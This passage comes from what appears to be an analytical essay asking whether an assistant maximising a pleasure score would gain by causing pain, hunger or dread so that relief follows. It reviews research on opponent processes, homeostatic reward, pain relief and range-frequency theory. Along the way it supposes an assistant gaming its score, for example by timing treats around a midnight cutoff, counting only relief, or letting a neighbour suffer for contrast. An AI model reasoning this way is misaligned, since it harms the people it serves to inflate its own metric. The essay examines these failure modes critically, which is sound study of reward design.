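Solomon describes another test of the growth of b, by Overmier and colleagues. Their dogs had learned to respond repeatedly to avoid shocks, so faster responding indicated more fear. In separate sessions, the dogs received 300 shocks, and a signal came on at the end of each of the first 40 or each of the last 40. The signal from the early shocks later made the dogs slightly more fearful, while the signal from the late shocks reduced their avoidance responses by about 40 percent. This is good evidence that the end of a shock becomes more calming with repetition, though it doesn't show that the calm is worth the shocks.

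Solomon summarizes Epstein's observations of a similar change in military parachutists. They are terrified on their first jumps and land looking stunned. After a few minutes they begin to smile and chatter, and the mood lasts about ten minutes. Experienced jumpers look tense or eager beforehand and report a thrill during the fall. After landing they leap, shout and talk excitedly, often for two to three hours. One sport parachutist, a psychiatrist, told Solomon that his high lasted eight hours.

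Such long after-reactions make a k above 1 plausible for experienced parachutists, since two hours of exhilaration can match ten minutes of fear at a twelfth of the average intensity. But some of the exhilaration may come from landing safely and celebrating together. Jumpers may also become less afraid because they learn that the parachute opens, which requires no growing b-process. People who stayed terrified presumably stopped jumping, so the experienced jumpers are those whose fear faded.

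The sauna evidence is weaker. Solomon says that new bathers typically report burning pain and sometimes fear, followed by brief relief. Regular bathers find the heat exciting and then feel exhilarated for one to two hours. He gives no ratings and no count of bathers, and people who disliked the sauna had little reason to become regulars.

None of this evidence measures whether k exceeds 1 in summed feeling. Testing that would require recording how people feel from before a sauna until the after-reaction has gone, on their first visits and again after many visits, and comparing those hours with the same hours on ordinary days. Solomon and Corbit describe the weakened pain and strengthened pleasure as "a reasonable trade-off", but they are explaining why people keep coming back, which concerns wanting rather than liking.

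Relief after stress may also cause physical harm that a record of feelings would not show. Desiderato and colleagues put rats through a stressful conflict between two kinds of shock. Rats that had six hours of it followed by two hours of rest and safety averaged more than nine stomach ulcers, compared with a little over three for rats that had eight hours of it. Solomon takes this as a sign that the b-process may damage the body, since it acts alone once the stress has ended. If so, the assistant's relief periods could be making the person ill.

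### Drug tests, learned cues and students

If a chemical produces the b-process, a drug that blocks the chemical should also block the pleasure after pain. Solomon suggested that the chemical might be endorphins, opiate-like substances that the brain releases under certain kinds of stress. He predicted that an injection of naloxone, which blocks the effects of opiates, would make a regular sauna bather feel the heat as painfully as a beginner does and would prevent the exhilaration afterwards.

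The results were mixed. In Solomon's laboratory, repeated shocks became less effective at teaching rats a fear reaction, and naloxone reversed this. Other researchers found that naloxone increased rats' reactions to heat on the tail and people's reactions to shocks. But it didn't increase the pain caused by formalin injections, or the pain people reported when they put a hand in very cold water.

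Solomon replied that most such experiments test the wrong subjects. In someone new to a pain, b is small, so blocking it changes little. The decisive experiment would be to give naloxone to people who are already well accustomed to the cold water. This is a fair reply to the negative results, but the prediction remains untested. Even a positive result would show only that endorphins contribute to b, not that k exceeds 1.

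Shepard Siegel's experiments with morphine raised a different objection to Solomon's theory, in which b grows through repetition alone and learned associations are additional but not essential. Rats that had received morphine in one setting were more tolerant of it there than in an unfamiliar one. When Siegel injected them with harmless salt water in the familiar setting, they became more sensitive to pain, the opposite of morphine's effect. The rats seemed to have learned to associate the place with the drug and to be counteracting it in advance.

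Solomon answered that babies born to mothers addicted to opiates are highly tolerant to opiates at birth and go through severe withdrawal, even though everything around them has just changed. If tolerance depended entirely on familiar surroundings, these babies shouldn't be tolerant. The ducklings that saw the object for six unbroken minutes also support Solomon, because they were strongly distressed the first time it was removed, before they could have learned from earlier removals. Solomon accepted that learning could add to the effect and said his laboratory was trying to separate the two.

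The assistant's schedule depends on who is right. If b is partly a learned response to a place, the assistant should keep pains in the same setting, to make b as strong as possible, and vary the setting of pleasures. A bather who had built up a strong after-reaction at one sauna might have a much weaker one at another.

A few studies have tested this directly in people. In *Does negative affect beget positive affect?*, Paul Siegel (not Shepard) and Craig (1979) gave college students a checklist of mood adjectives just before and just after a final exam. Unpleasant feelings decreased and euphoria increased, as the theory predicts. But students are probably less happy than usual just before an exam, so some or all of the improvement could be a return to normal. The study also doesn't show whether the pleasure afterwards made up for the hours of dread.

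*Induction of depressed mood* (1984) reports a more demanding test. The experimenters randomly assigned people to a procedure that induces depressed mood or to one of two control groups, and asked about their mood before, during and several times after. The results didn't fully meet strict criteria for an opponent process. The experimenters concluded that the theory may not apply to induced depressed mood, but acknowledged that their design may have had weaknesses. Depressed mood is one of the unpleasant states an assistant could most easily induce, so this result counts against using it to produce a pleasant after-reaction.

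Even the ducklings don't fit the theory perfectly. They usually start calling several seconds after the object disappears, but under the theory b should appear as soon as a ends. Eiserer (1990), in *Effects of environmental novelty on distress vocalizations of ducklings*, found that an unfamiliar and presumably frightening stimulus shortened the pause. He considers the combined effect of fear and separation compatible with the theory but the pause itself a problem for it. Such a short delay hardly affects a sum over minutes or hours, but it suggests that more than simple subtraction is involved.

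Solomon himself grew suspicious of the theory because every experiment his group designed had failed to refute it, and he wondered whether it "overexplains". The concern is reasonable, because the theory allows b to be absent, brief or months long depending on the feeling, and has no rule for predicting which. According to *The dynamic opponent relativity model*, neuropsychological models have largely left the theory out in recent decades.

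### Dose and frequency

Henry, Pedersen and colleagues (2024) developed the mathematics further in *A Hormetic Approach to the Value-Loading Problem*, which proposes a way to limit how often AI systems repeat an action. They model each repetition of an activity as a dose of a drug that triggers a short, strong a-process and then a longer, weaker b-process. The a-process has the larger effect at low levels in the body, and the b-process has the larger effect at high levels. Without this curved response, k would be the same however often the person repeated the activity.

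In this model, b accumulates because the next dose arrives before the last one has cleared, so it doesn't need to grow stronger through use. With the default settings, b clears only a fifth as fast as a. A pleasant activity can therefore give a positive total when done rarely and a negative one when done often. In the long-run formula, the average feeling depends only on dose multiplied by frequency, so halving each dose and giving it twice as often would leave the average unchanged.

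Suppose, for example, that k is 0.2 times the number of repetitions in a day, and that each repetition has a primary feeling of 10, either pleasant or unpleasant.

| Repetitions a day | k | Net total, pleasure | Net total, pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 8 | −8 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 12 | −12 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 12 | −12 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 8 | −8 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.2 | −12 | 12 |

Two or three helpings of the treat a day give the highest total of pleasure minus displeasure. Four helpings still bring more pleasure than displeasure, but the fourth lowers the day's total by 4 because it enlarges the after-reaction to all of them. An assistant that checked only whether the treat was still worthwhile on average would serve it too often.

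A moderate number of pains gives the lowest total pleasure, the opposite of the pattern for pleasures. Two or three pains a day leave a lower total than one, and the total becomes positive only at six. This assumes that k keeps rising with frequency. Henry and colleagues model activities that start out pleasant, so their results don't show that pains behave this way.

They also note that a simulation that stops too soon makes the total look better than it is, because the pleasant a-process ends before the unpleasant b-process. An assistant whose daily score stops counting at midnight therefore has another reason to schedule pleasures late in the day, since most of the after-reaction to a dessert at half past eleven falls on the next day. The assistant would schedule a sauna in the morning, because the discomfort of a late one would lower that day's score and most of the relief would come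 after midnight.

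## What relief is worth once the discomfort is counted

"Relief" can mean several things, which add different amounts to the assistant's score. Suppose a headache feels like −5 for an hour and then stops. The person may go back to feeling neutral, or they may feel good for a while, say +3 for the next hour. Relief can also mean the extra pleasure of getting something a person was short of, as when someone enjoys water more because they are thirsty.

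When the headache ends and the person returns to neutral, their feeling improves by 5, but the total for the two hours is still −5. If they feel +3 in the second hour, the total is −2, and they would need to feel +5 to break even. With a need, as with the delayed lunch, only the extra enjoyment can make up for the discomfort. An assistant that scored improvements instead of feelings would credit itself with 5 for a headache it had caused, or with 8 if the person felt +3 afterwards.

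### Plato's middle state

Plato thought that people often mistake the return to neutral for pleasure. In Book IX of the *Republic* (583c–585a), Socrates places a state of rest between pleasure and pain. Sick people say that nothing is more pleasant than health, although they hadn't noticed this before they fell ill, and people in severe pain say the same about the pain stopping. They are praising rest. Yet when an enjoyment stops, the same state of rest seems painful. Rest would then have to be both pleasant and painful, although it is neither. Socrates adds that pleasure and pain are both movements in the soul, and rest is not a movement.

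Socrates concludes that rest merely appears pleasant next to pain and painful next to pleasure. He compares this to someone who is carried from the bottom of a place to the middle and, never having seen the top, thinks he has reached it. He doesn't say this of every pleasure. Smells, for instance, can be very pleasant without any pain beforehand.

If he is right about relief, causing someone discomfort in order to relieve it is a pure loss, because the relief only returns them to the neutral state they could have had anyway. The obvious reply is that whatever feels pleasant is pleasant. A traveller can be wrong about how high he is because his height doesn't depend on what he thinks, but a person can't be wrong in that way about how good a moment feels, because there is no fact apart from the feeling. The argument about rest also assumes that rest feels the same after a pain as after an enjoyment.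 If contrast changes the feeling itself, the same circumstances can be pleasant on one occasion and painful on another without contradiction.

The reply is convincing if the total adds up felt pleasure, but it doesn't solve the problem of measuring that pleasure. People who have just stopped hurting may rate how they feel by comparing it with how they felt a minute ago, and call a neutral state pleasant. Their ratings would then make relief look more valuable than it is.

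The eighteenth-century Italian writer Pietro Verri held that all pleasure is relief from pain, and that the pleasure can't exceed the pain removed. On his view, an agent that caused pain in order to relieve it would never produce more pleasure than pain.

### Why a hungrier person gets more from a sandwich

Verri's limit has a modern counterpart in a mathematical model of bodily needs. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, assume that the body has a setpoint, an ideal level for each quantity it regulates, such as blood sugar or temperature. The "drive" is a measure of how far the body is from the setpoint. The reward from anything that happens is the reduction in drive:

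reward = drive before − drive after.

Anything that increases the drive gives a negative reward. With one need and convenient settings, the drive is the square of the gap between the body's state and the setpoint. This explains why food is more rewarding to a hungrier animal. A sandwich that closes the gap by 2 gives a reward of 4 to someone whose gap is 2, because the drive falls from 4 to 0, and a reward of 8 to someone whose gap is 3, because the drive falls from 9 to 1.

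This looks like a reason to delay lunch. Suppose the person's gap is 2 at noon and hunger adds 1 by two o'clock, whether or not they have eaten. The numbers here and below are new illustrations of the model.

| | Lunch at noon | Lunch at two |
|---|---|---|
| Reward from the sandwich | +8 − 4 = +4 | +8 |
| Reward from getting hungrier | −1 | −5 |
| Total by two o'clock | +3 | +3 |

The noon sandwich gives 4 less reward than the late one. But getting hungrier subtracts only 1 after a meal, when the person starts from the setpoint, and 5 without one. The extra reward for the late sandwich exactly cancels the extra discomfort of waiting for it. This is another case of path independence, because the total is the drive at the start minus the drive at the end, however the steps are arranged.

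The result is very different for an agent that counts reductions in drive but not increases. Letting the gap grow from 0 to 3 and then closing it gives −9 and +9, but this agent counts only the +9. Ten such cycles give it a score of 90, although the person ends each one where they began. Because drive is the square of the gap, the agent also prefers long deprivation to short, and would serve meals as rarely as it could. If hunger grows at a steady rate, two cycles to a gap of 3 take as long as one cycle to a gap of 6, but the two short cycles score 18 in total and the long one scores 36.

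### What discounting changes

An agent that counts both directions but doesn't discount the future has no reason to cause hunger, and none to prevent it. Keramati and Gutkin argue that this is why animals need to discount. Let γ be the weight of the next period relative to this one, and let D₀, D₁, D₂ and so on be the drive at successive times. The discounted total is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

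Each later drive appears twice, once as the cost of reaching it and once, with a smaller weight, as the reward for leaving it. Collecting the terms gives

total reward = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …).

The starting drive is fixed, so an agent with γ below 1 gets the most reward by keeping the discounted sum of later drives as small as possible. Keramati and Gutkin prove this for paths that end at the setpoint. It also holds when comparing two paths that reach the same drive at the same time, as the two lunches do. With γ at 0.9, lunch at noon gives 4 − 0.9 × 1 = 3.1, and lunch at two gives −5 + 0.9 × 8 = 2.2. Waiting raises the person's drive to 9, and the difference of 0.9 between the two lunches is a tenth of that.

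Discounting protects the person only because the hunger comes before the relief. A score that gave later moments more weight would have the opposite effect. If the second step counted 1.1 times as much as the first, lunch at two would score higher, 3.8 to 2.9. An evening questionnaire that mostly reflects how the day ended could push the assistant toward the later lunch.

The assistant's own score gives every minute the same weight, so discounting doesn't settle the matter for it. The answer depends on whether hunger feels bad only while it grows or for as long as it lasts. Keramati and Gutkin's illustration of discounting obscures this distinction. They describe an hour's hill walk between two fixed places, with height standing for drive. If early heights count more, the walker should go straight down and stay at the bottom as long as possible. Spending most of the hour at the bottom also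 gives a lower total when all heights count equally. Keramati and Gutkin write that the summed height then depends only on the two end points, but that is true of the sum of the climbs and descents, not the sum of the heights.

In the model, someone who stays equally hungry for two hours has a reward of zero throughout, though few hungry people would call those hours neutral. Suppose we also subtract a tenth of the drive in each period for the discomfort of being hungry. Without discounting, lunch at noon then gives 3 − 0.1 × (0 + 1) = 2.9, and lunch at two gives 3 − 0.1 × (9 + 1) = 2.0. The assistant serves lunch at noon, which is better by the same margin of 0.9. Keramati and Gutkin offer their reward as the quantity animals learn from, so subtracting a penalty for lasting hunger doesn't contradict their theory. It only means that their reward doesn't fully measure how an animal feels.

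Two further parts of the model count against deprivation. One need can reduce the reward from meeting another. With the settings used here, the drive for two needs together is the square root of hunger⁴ + thirst⁴. A drink that closes a thirst gap of 2 is worth 4 to someone who isn't hungry, but only about 0.85 to someone with a hunger gap of 3. Making a person hungry would therefore reduce pleasures unrelated to food. Keramati and Gutkin also add a fixed bonus for very tasty food, to explain why people keep eating when they are full. The bonus comes with every serving and doesn't increase with hunger, so an agent would get more of it from frequent small treats than from a rare feast.

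Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024) used this kind of reward in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* to train a simulated four-legged animal to look for two kinds of food in a walled arena. They made the reward proportional to the reduction in squared distance from the animal's target nutrient levels, minus small penalties for effort and bad posture, and they discounted future rewards. The trained animals balanced the two nutrients in ways that resemble the long-run feeding of real animals. A run ended if either nutrient strayed too far from its target, which gave the animals a second reason not to starve themselves for a better meal.

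The theory covers only rewards that meet a bodily need, and Keramati and Gutkin say that extending it to company or novelty is an open problem. Even for bodily needs, meeting the need doesn't always reward an animal. In a 1969 experiment they describe, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that delivered the same amount to the stomach. Water by either route made them stop seeking more. Pecking shows what the animals wanted rather than what they enjoyed, but the result suggests that an assistant couldn't assume that removing a deficit would bring relief.

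### How pleasant the end of a pain is

Physical pain allows a more direct test of whether relief rises above neutral, because experimenters can stop it at a chosen moment. They can then measure the startle reflex, which people can't easily adjust to please an experimenter. *How absent negativity relates to affect and motivation* reports that a startle response behind the ear, which tends to be stronger in pleasant states, increased from baseline after pain stopped, while the eye-blink startle decreased. Both changes suggest that relief is more than a return to neutral, which counts against Plato's account.

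Tanimoto, Heisenberg and Gerber (2004) gave fruit flies an odour and an electric shock, and varied the timing. Flies that smelled the odour before the shock later avoided it, while flies that smelled it just after the shock later approached it. This shows that the end of a shock can work as a reward, but not that the flies felt pleasure, much less that they gained on balance.

People's ratings give some idea of how relief compares with pain. *The Perception and Endogenous Modulation of Pain* describes a 2008 experiment in which volunteers rated their relief when painful heat suddenly stopped. The relief was less intense than the pain and increased with it. Bitar, Marchand and Potvin (2018) report in *Pleasant Pain Relief and Inhibitory Conditioned Pain Modulation* that the heat in that experiment lasted 3 seconds, while the relief peaked at about 35 percent of its scale and lasted about 8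 seconds. If the relief faded steadily from that peak, it would offset 3 seconds of pain at about 47 percent of a comparable scale, but not much stronger pain.

Bitar and her co-authors found that longer pain was followed by much longer relief. They had 27 healthy volunteers hold an arm in water at 10°C for two minutes. The volunteers rated the unpleasantness at 47.9 out of 100 on average. They then rated their relief every 30 seconds for four minutes, where 0 meant relief without pleasure and 100 meant relief with the most intense pleasure possible. Relief averaged 40.0 and was still 26.3 at the end. Henri, Marchand and colleagues (2022), in *Inter-subject variability of pleasant pain relief using a data-driven approach*, repeated the procedure with 122 volunteers and got similar averages of 43.6 for unpleasantness and 41.2 for relief.

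Neither team added the discomfort and the relief together. Multiplying Henri and colleagues' averages by the minutes gives −87 for the cold and +165 for the relief, a surplus of about 78. For the smaller study, the surplus is about 64. Taken at face value, these surpluses are the best evidence so far that relief can outweigh the pain before it, even on the first occasion and without the growth through repetition that opponent-process theory relies on.

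There are several reasons not to take these figures at face value. The two scales have different units, and the surplus in the larger study disappears if one point of unpleasantness is as bad as 1.9 points of relief are good. The relief scale had no negative values, so a volunteer whose arm still ached could answer no lower than zero. The experimenters had also told people what to expect by asking them to imagine coming home to a warm house after twenty minutes in a snowstorm at −30°C. Nobody sat through the same six minutes without the cold water, and the surplus would also disappear if a person doing so would have felt ordinary contentment worth 13 points on the relief scale. However, the ratings stopped before the relief had faded, so the total relief was larger than the amount measured.

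Henri and colleagues sorted the volunteers into four groups by how unpleasant they found the water over the two minutes. The last column is a new calculation from their averages.

| Unpleasantness over 2 minutes | Relief over 4 minutes | Relief minus unpleasantness, times minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 11.5 | 22.8 | +68 |
| 38.5 | 36.3 | +68 |
| 55.0 | 50.6 | +92 |
| 67.7 | 56.7 | +91 |

People who hardly minded the water had a surplus of 68, the same as people who found it more than three times as unpleasant. The second group's extra relief exactly matched their extra displeasure, as in the simplest models. Most of the surplus therefore seems to come from something other than the pain, such as how people used the scale, the story about the snowstorm, or the pleasure of being warm and finished. The comparison is between different people, so it can't show how colder water would have affected any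 one of them. But it gives the assistant little reason to think that hurting someone more would leave them better off.

### Being spared something worse

People can also feel relief when a pain they expected doesn't come. In *Relief as a Reward*, Leknes, Lee and colleagues (2011) showed 18 volunteers a six-second warning of intense heat. Half the time the heat came and lasted five seconds, and half the time a message told them they were safe. On scales that ran to 10, they rated the relief at 6.6, the pain at 7.5 and the dread during the warning at 6.3.

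In one painful trial and one safe one, the two warnings add up to 12 seconds of dread, or about 76 units, and the heat adds about 38. At a constant 6.6, the relief would have to last 17 seconds to make up for both, more than twice as long as the relief in the 2008 experiment. Leknes and her colleagues didn't measure how long their volunteers' relief lasted. The volunteers also imagined pleasant things during part of the session, such as a warm bath or a sunny day, and rated those at 7.5, higher than the relief.

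Volunteers who felt more dread also reported more relief, with a correlation of 0.62, and pessimists reported more of both. But in the cold-water study by Bitar and colleagues, more anxious volunteers felt less relief. Leknes and colleagues cite research in which some people found waiting for a pain worse than the pain itself.

The brain scans support the claim that this relief is a reward, but not that it is a large one. The message of safety and the imagined pleasures activated some of the same areas at the front of the brain. Activity in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in pleasure and responses to unexpected rewards, was higher in people who rated their relief as more pleasant, although it didn't rise across the group as a whole. The rating scale started at neutral, so it couldn't record a feeling that was still bad but less so than before. That matters because *How absent negativity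 relates to affect and motivation* reviews research in which signals that a threatened pain wouldn't come were less unpleasant than the threat but still more unpleasant than the baseline.

A later experiment comes closest to showing what a whole period of pain and relief feels like. In *The importance of context*, Leknes, Berna and colleagues (2013) gave 16 volunteers the same moderately painful heat, about 49°C, in two sessions. The alternative was a pleasant warmth in one session and intense pain in the other, and each outcome came up half the time. Volunteers rated the sensation from −5 (very painful) to +5 (very pleasant).

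| | Alternative is warmth | Alternative is intense pain |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate pain | −1.2 | +1.1 |
| The alternative | +2.6 | −4.0 |
| Average of the two | +0.7 | −1.45 |

The moderate pain became slightly pleasant when the volunteers had feared something worse. Their ratings probably reflected what they felt rather than politeness, because their skin response and the activity in two pain-related brain areas also fell. But the session that produced the pleasant pain was much worse overall. Contrast improved the rating of the moderate pain by 2.3 points, while replacing warmth with intense pain worsened the rating by 6.6. The averages in the last row are a new calculation and leave out the dread, which volunteers rated at 5.7 in the session with intense pain and 2.7 in the other.

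An assistant might try carrying out the threat less often. If the moderate pain stayed at +1.1, intense pain would have to come up in no more than about one trial in thirteen for the session with the threat to match the other one. The effect would probably weaken well before that, as people learned that the intense pain rarely came.

Leknes and her colleagues also expect the effect to shrink or vanish if moderate pain, intense pain and warmth all occur in the same session. They base this on recordings from monkeys, whose brain cells responded to a neutral outcome as if it were a reward when the only alternative was unpleasant, but not when rewards were also available. An ordinary day already includes rewards such as lunch, conversation and a warm room, so the assistant might have to take those away before a mild pain could feel good.

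## Whether the contrast can be had without the suffering

A low can produce enough pleasure to outweigh its suffering and still be a bad choice, because the assistant may be able to get as much pleasure with less suffering. Premise 5 is that it can't. The fairest test of that premise starts with the theory of pleasure most favorable to rare lows.

### One bad lunch among ten good ones

The psychologist Parducci (1968), in *The Relativism of Absolute Judgments*, proposed that happiness is a negatively skewed distribution, meaning one in which most events lie near the top of the range and a few lie far below. The proposal comes from his range-frequency theory, which he summarizes in *Utility versus pleasure* (2011). People judge an event by comparing it with the other events they have in mind. Its range value, R, is its position between the worst and the best of them, from 0 to 1. Its frequency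 value, F, is its rank, meaning the share of those events that lie below it. Then

pleasantness = wR + (1 − w)F,

where Parducci sets the weight w at 0.5, and a pleasantness of 0.5 is neutral.

Suppose a person has ten lunches in mind, five worth 80 and five worth 100. On the range scale, the lunches worth 80 score 0 and those worth 100 score 1, so the average is 0.5. If the person adds one lunch worth 0, it scores 0, the lunches worth 80 rise to 0.8, and those worth 100 stay at 1. The average rises to 9/11, or about 0.82, even with the bad lunch included.

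The average rank doesn't rise in the same way, because it is always the middle of the order, however good or bad the events are. A bad lunch at the bottom moves every other lunch up slightly, but those gains add up to exactly what the bad lunch loses. With equal weights on range and rank, the overall average therefore rises only to 0.66.

| Lunches in mind | Average range value | Average rank | Average pleasantness |
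|---|---|---|---|
| Five at 80, five at 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The same, plus one at 0 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| The same ten, plus one at 200 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| One at 80, nine at 100 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

Parducci's evidence comes from undergraduates who rated how pleasant it was to win between 1 and 30 cents a trial. He compares two conditions with the same average win, 14 cents. Most wins were near the top of the range in one condition and near the bottom in the other. The theory predicts average ratings of 0.58 and 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the actual averages were within 0.005 of these. If people had compared each win with the average win, as in the simplest adapting-baseline model, the average ratings would have been equal. Parducci reports similar effects for the sweetness of lemonade and the loudness of melodies.

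Researchers still disagree about the role of rank. Putnam-Farr and Morewedge (2021) found no significant effect of rank in one of their salary studies. *Contextual effects in salary satisfaction* replies that their studies were not designed to be a powerful test of this. If rank doesn't matter at all, w is 1 and a low has its full effect.

Even so, the theory favours suffering less than it first seems to. The worst thing that happened to Parducci's students was winning very little. The highest average in the table comes from serving the better lunch nine times in ten, when the worst lunch is worth 80. So the assistant doesn't need a terrible lunch if it can supply enough of the better one.

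The agent could also avoid rare treats. One lunch worth 200 makes all the others look poor and lowers average pleasantness from 0.50 to 0.33. Parducci says that in his experiment, replacing a single 21-cent win with a 30-cent one would increase the money won but reduce average pleasantness from 0.58 to neutral. People may not want the agent to withhold these treats. In a computer game Parducci designed, players chose where an imaginary salesman would work. The neighbourhoods with higher earnings had more days that were disappointing compared with their best days. The longer people played, the more they chose those neighbourhoods and the fewer points they won. But Parducci's own theory determined the points, so the game shows what people choose, not what they would have enjoyed.

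### How long one low lasts

The bad lunch raises the average only while the person remembers it, so it should come before the good ones. On the range scale, it lowers the total by 0.5 (the distance from neutral to the bottom) and adds an average of 0.4 to each later lunch. If the person forgets it after one lunch, the total falls by 0.1. If they remember it for ten, the net gain is 3.5, and for a year of daily lunches it is about 145. A person with a long memory therefore needs very few lows. If the memory of one low lasted a lifetime, most adults would already have had the one they need, since nearly everyone has been ill, cold or hungry at some time.

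The theory doesn't determine how long that is. Parducci accepts that real life is too complex for anyone to identify which events a person is comparing.

A more serious problem is that the worst event in mind always scores 0, however bad it is. If the bad lunch were worth −900 instead of 0, the lunches worth 80 would rise from 0.8 to 0.98, and the loss from the low would still be 0.5. On this scale, the assistant should choose the worst low it could arrange. Each event also counts once, however long it lasts, so a day of agony reduces the total no more than a bad sandwich does.

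That is plausible for ratings, because nobody can give a rating below the bottom of the scale, but not for feelings. In the example, the ten good lunches gain 4 on the range scale, so the low stops increasing total pleasure if it really feels more than eight times as bad as the bottom of the scale can express. Parducci himself says it is difficult to assess whether ratings of pleasantness indicate how much pleasure people feel. His results are good evidence that a rare small prize makes ordinary prizes seem better, but we can learn little about pain from them.

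### Remembering a low

Parducci's equation depends on the set of events a person has in mind. If a low could enter that set without the person living through it now, the ten good lunches would average 0.9 on the range scale and there would be no bad lunch to subtract. The substitute could even be less effective than a real bad lunch. A remembered or imagined low that counted as a lunch worth 33, instead of 0, would produce the same total gain of 3.5.

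Memory is the obvious source of contrast, and the assistant would only need to ask people to recall a time when they were worse off. *Happiness and Memory* (Liberman, Boehm and colleagues, 2009) describes a study by Affleck and colleagues in which people with chronic pain were in a better mood after doing this.

But recalling a low can also hurt. On Tversky and Griffin's account, the net effect depends on the balance between that hurt and the benefit of the comparison. Suppose each memory of a miserable week takes away 2 units of pleasure, and comparing a meal with that week adds 3. If every memory comes during a meal, each one produces a net gain of 1. If half the memories come at night, when there is nothing to compare, every two memories take away 4 and add only 3, a net loss of 1.

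The pain of deprivation may also affect more of life than the contrast improves. *Today's misery and yesterday's happiness* argues that a present misfortune can make people sad, which makes their past look worse in general, or serve as a standard of comparison, which makes their past look better. The benefit should be limited to the same area of life as the misfortune, the paper argues, because a standard has to be applicable to what is being judged. By the same reasoning, a week of bad lunches might improve later lunches but not an evening with friends, while lingering resentment could spoil both.

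Liberman and colleagues had about 230 American students recall a negative event from their past and rate from 1 to 7 how far various statements applied to them. Some statements were about lasting hurt, such as "This event still hurts today," and others were about favourable contrast, such as "I realize how much better things are now."

| | Happiest third | Middle third | Unhappiest third |
|---|---|---|---|
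| Lasting hurt | 3.79 | 4.21 | 4.62 |
| Favourable contrast | 4.45 | 4.49 | 3.94 |

The happiest students agreed more with the statements about contrast, and the unhappiest agreed more with those about hurt. Agreement doesn't measure an amount of pleasure, so subtracting one row from another wouldn't give a net balance. Unhappiness may also cause the lasting hurt rather than result from it. Still, the pattern gives the assistant a reason for caution, because the people with the most room for improvement may be the ones who keep hurting after a low.

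The research began partly with two Holocaust survivors whom the researchers knew. For one, the past was a source of everlasting sadness, and present happiness would have seemed indecent. For the other, similar experiences were a reason to savour everyday life. An agent that caused a severe low to create a lasting contrast couldn't know in advance which effect it would have. If the agent used an old memory instead, it could ask how the person feels about it, and the suffering would already have happened.

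### Imagining a low, or hearing about one

Imagination can provide the contrast without requiring even past suffering. In *It's a Wonderful Life*, Koo, Algoe and colleagues (2008) tested what happens when people imagine that something good had never happened.

In their first two studies, students chose an event they were grateful for. The researchers randomly assigned some to write about how it might never have happened and why it was surprising. Others wrote about how it was certain to happen and unsurprising, and a third group wrote nothing. All then rated 13 current feelings from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the ratings after reversing those for negative feelings. In a third study, other students read about one of these tasks and predicted how they would feel. The first study had 60 usable participants, the second 120 and the third 42.

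| | First study | Second study | Predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote how it might not have happened | 5.67 | 5.73 | 5.23 |
| Wrote how it was bound to happen | 4.77 | 5.32 | 5.68 |
| Wrote nothing | 5.06 | 5.19 | 4.01 |

In both studies, the people who imagined the absence of the event felt best. In the first, another 15 students only described their event and averaged 5.15, so thinking about something good wasn't enough. The people who made predictions expected the more pleasant-sounding task to feel better, but that difference was small enough to be due to chance.

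The fourth study involved 88 people who had been with their partners for at least five years and were fairly satisfied. They spent 15 to 20 minutes writing about how they might never have met their partner, how they did meet, or an unrelated topic. Satisfaction with the relationship rose by 0.18 points in the group that imagined never meeting, and changed by −0.03 and +0.01 in the others. The difference was barely statistically significant. When the researchers asked 16 people which task they would prefer, 14 chose to write about how they met.

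Koo and colleagues call some of the effects modest and say the exercise made happy people a little happier. They measured feelings only once, straight after the writing, so it isn't clear how people felt while imagining the loss or how long the benefit lasted. The instructions also asked people why the event was surprising, and answering that question may have helped on its own.

Imagining an absence may still compare well with real deprivation. The week without chocolate improved mood at the second tasting by 0.43 points on a five-point scale, compared with the control group. In the first two studies by Koo and colleagues, imagining an absence improved mood by 0.61 and 0.54 points on a seven-point scale, compared with writing nothing. Each gain is about a tenth of its scale, but imagining an absence took half a page of writing rather than a week of going without. The studies used different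 people and different lists of feelings, and none compared the two methods directly.

The exercise might become less effective if repeated too often. Koo and colleagues cite an unpublished study of a related exercise in which people who counted their blessings once a week for six weeks became happier, but people who did so three times a week did not. They also note that in earlier research, listing things to be grateful for worked best among people with neuromuscular disorders, perhaps because illness kept a worse alternative constantly in view. If so, real hardship could keep the contrast in view in a way that occasional imagining doesn't. But the exercise could equally have worked better for people in ill health because they had more room to improve.

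Other people's hardship can also provide a comparison. In a 1979 experiment by Dermer and colleagues, which Liberman and colleagues describe, participants who heard a realistic and appalling account of living conditions at the start of the twentieth century were more satisfied with their own lives than those who heard an idealized one, although satisfaction is a judgment and not momentary pleasure. A grim novel might have the same effect. History and fiction can provide the comparison without harming anyone new, but an assistant that counted only one person's pleasure would not object to making a neighbour suffer where that person could see it.

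Unlike false bad news, these substitutes don't require deception. A person can know that lunch is coming and still spend a minute thinking about not having it.

### Does pleasure need pain?

Pleasure might require a comparison, some variation or suffering, and these are three different requirements. Someone who confuses them might object that none of the substitutes above would work on a person who had never really suffered, because pleasure can't be felt at all without pain.

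If pleasure requires comparison, the comparison can be with something imagined or slightly less good. If pleasure has to change in order to continue, it could vary between mild and intense without ever falling below neutral. The assistant would have a reason to cause suffering only if pleasure required suffering itself. Parducci's theory, for example, requires only variation. If every lunch is worth 100, there is no range and the range value is undefined, but nine lunches worth 100 and one worth 80 provide enough variation.

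Psychiatrists use the word "hyperthymic" for people who are cheerful, energetic and optimistic most of the time. If pleasure depended on frequent suffering, their good mood should fade during long stretches when little goes wrong. It persists, which is good evidence that pleasure doesn't require regular suffering. This doesn't show that someone who has never suffered could feel pleasure, because hyperthymic people have been hurt and bereaved like everyone else. But if one past pain is enough, even a grazed knee in childhood, then people have already had it, and the agent gains nothing by adding another.

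Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman with a rare genetic mutation, is a more extreme case. Doctors reported in 2019 that she had felt almost no pain in her life, even after surgery, and very little anxiety or fear. They described her as happy and optimistic. One case can't establish a general rule, and she has presumably had disappointments, but it is hard to see how her pleasure could depend on contrast with pain.

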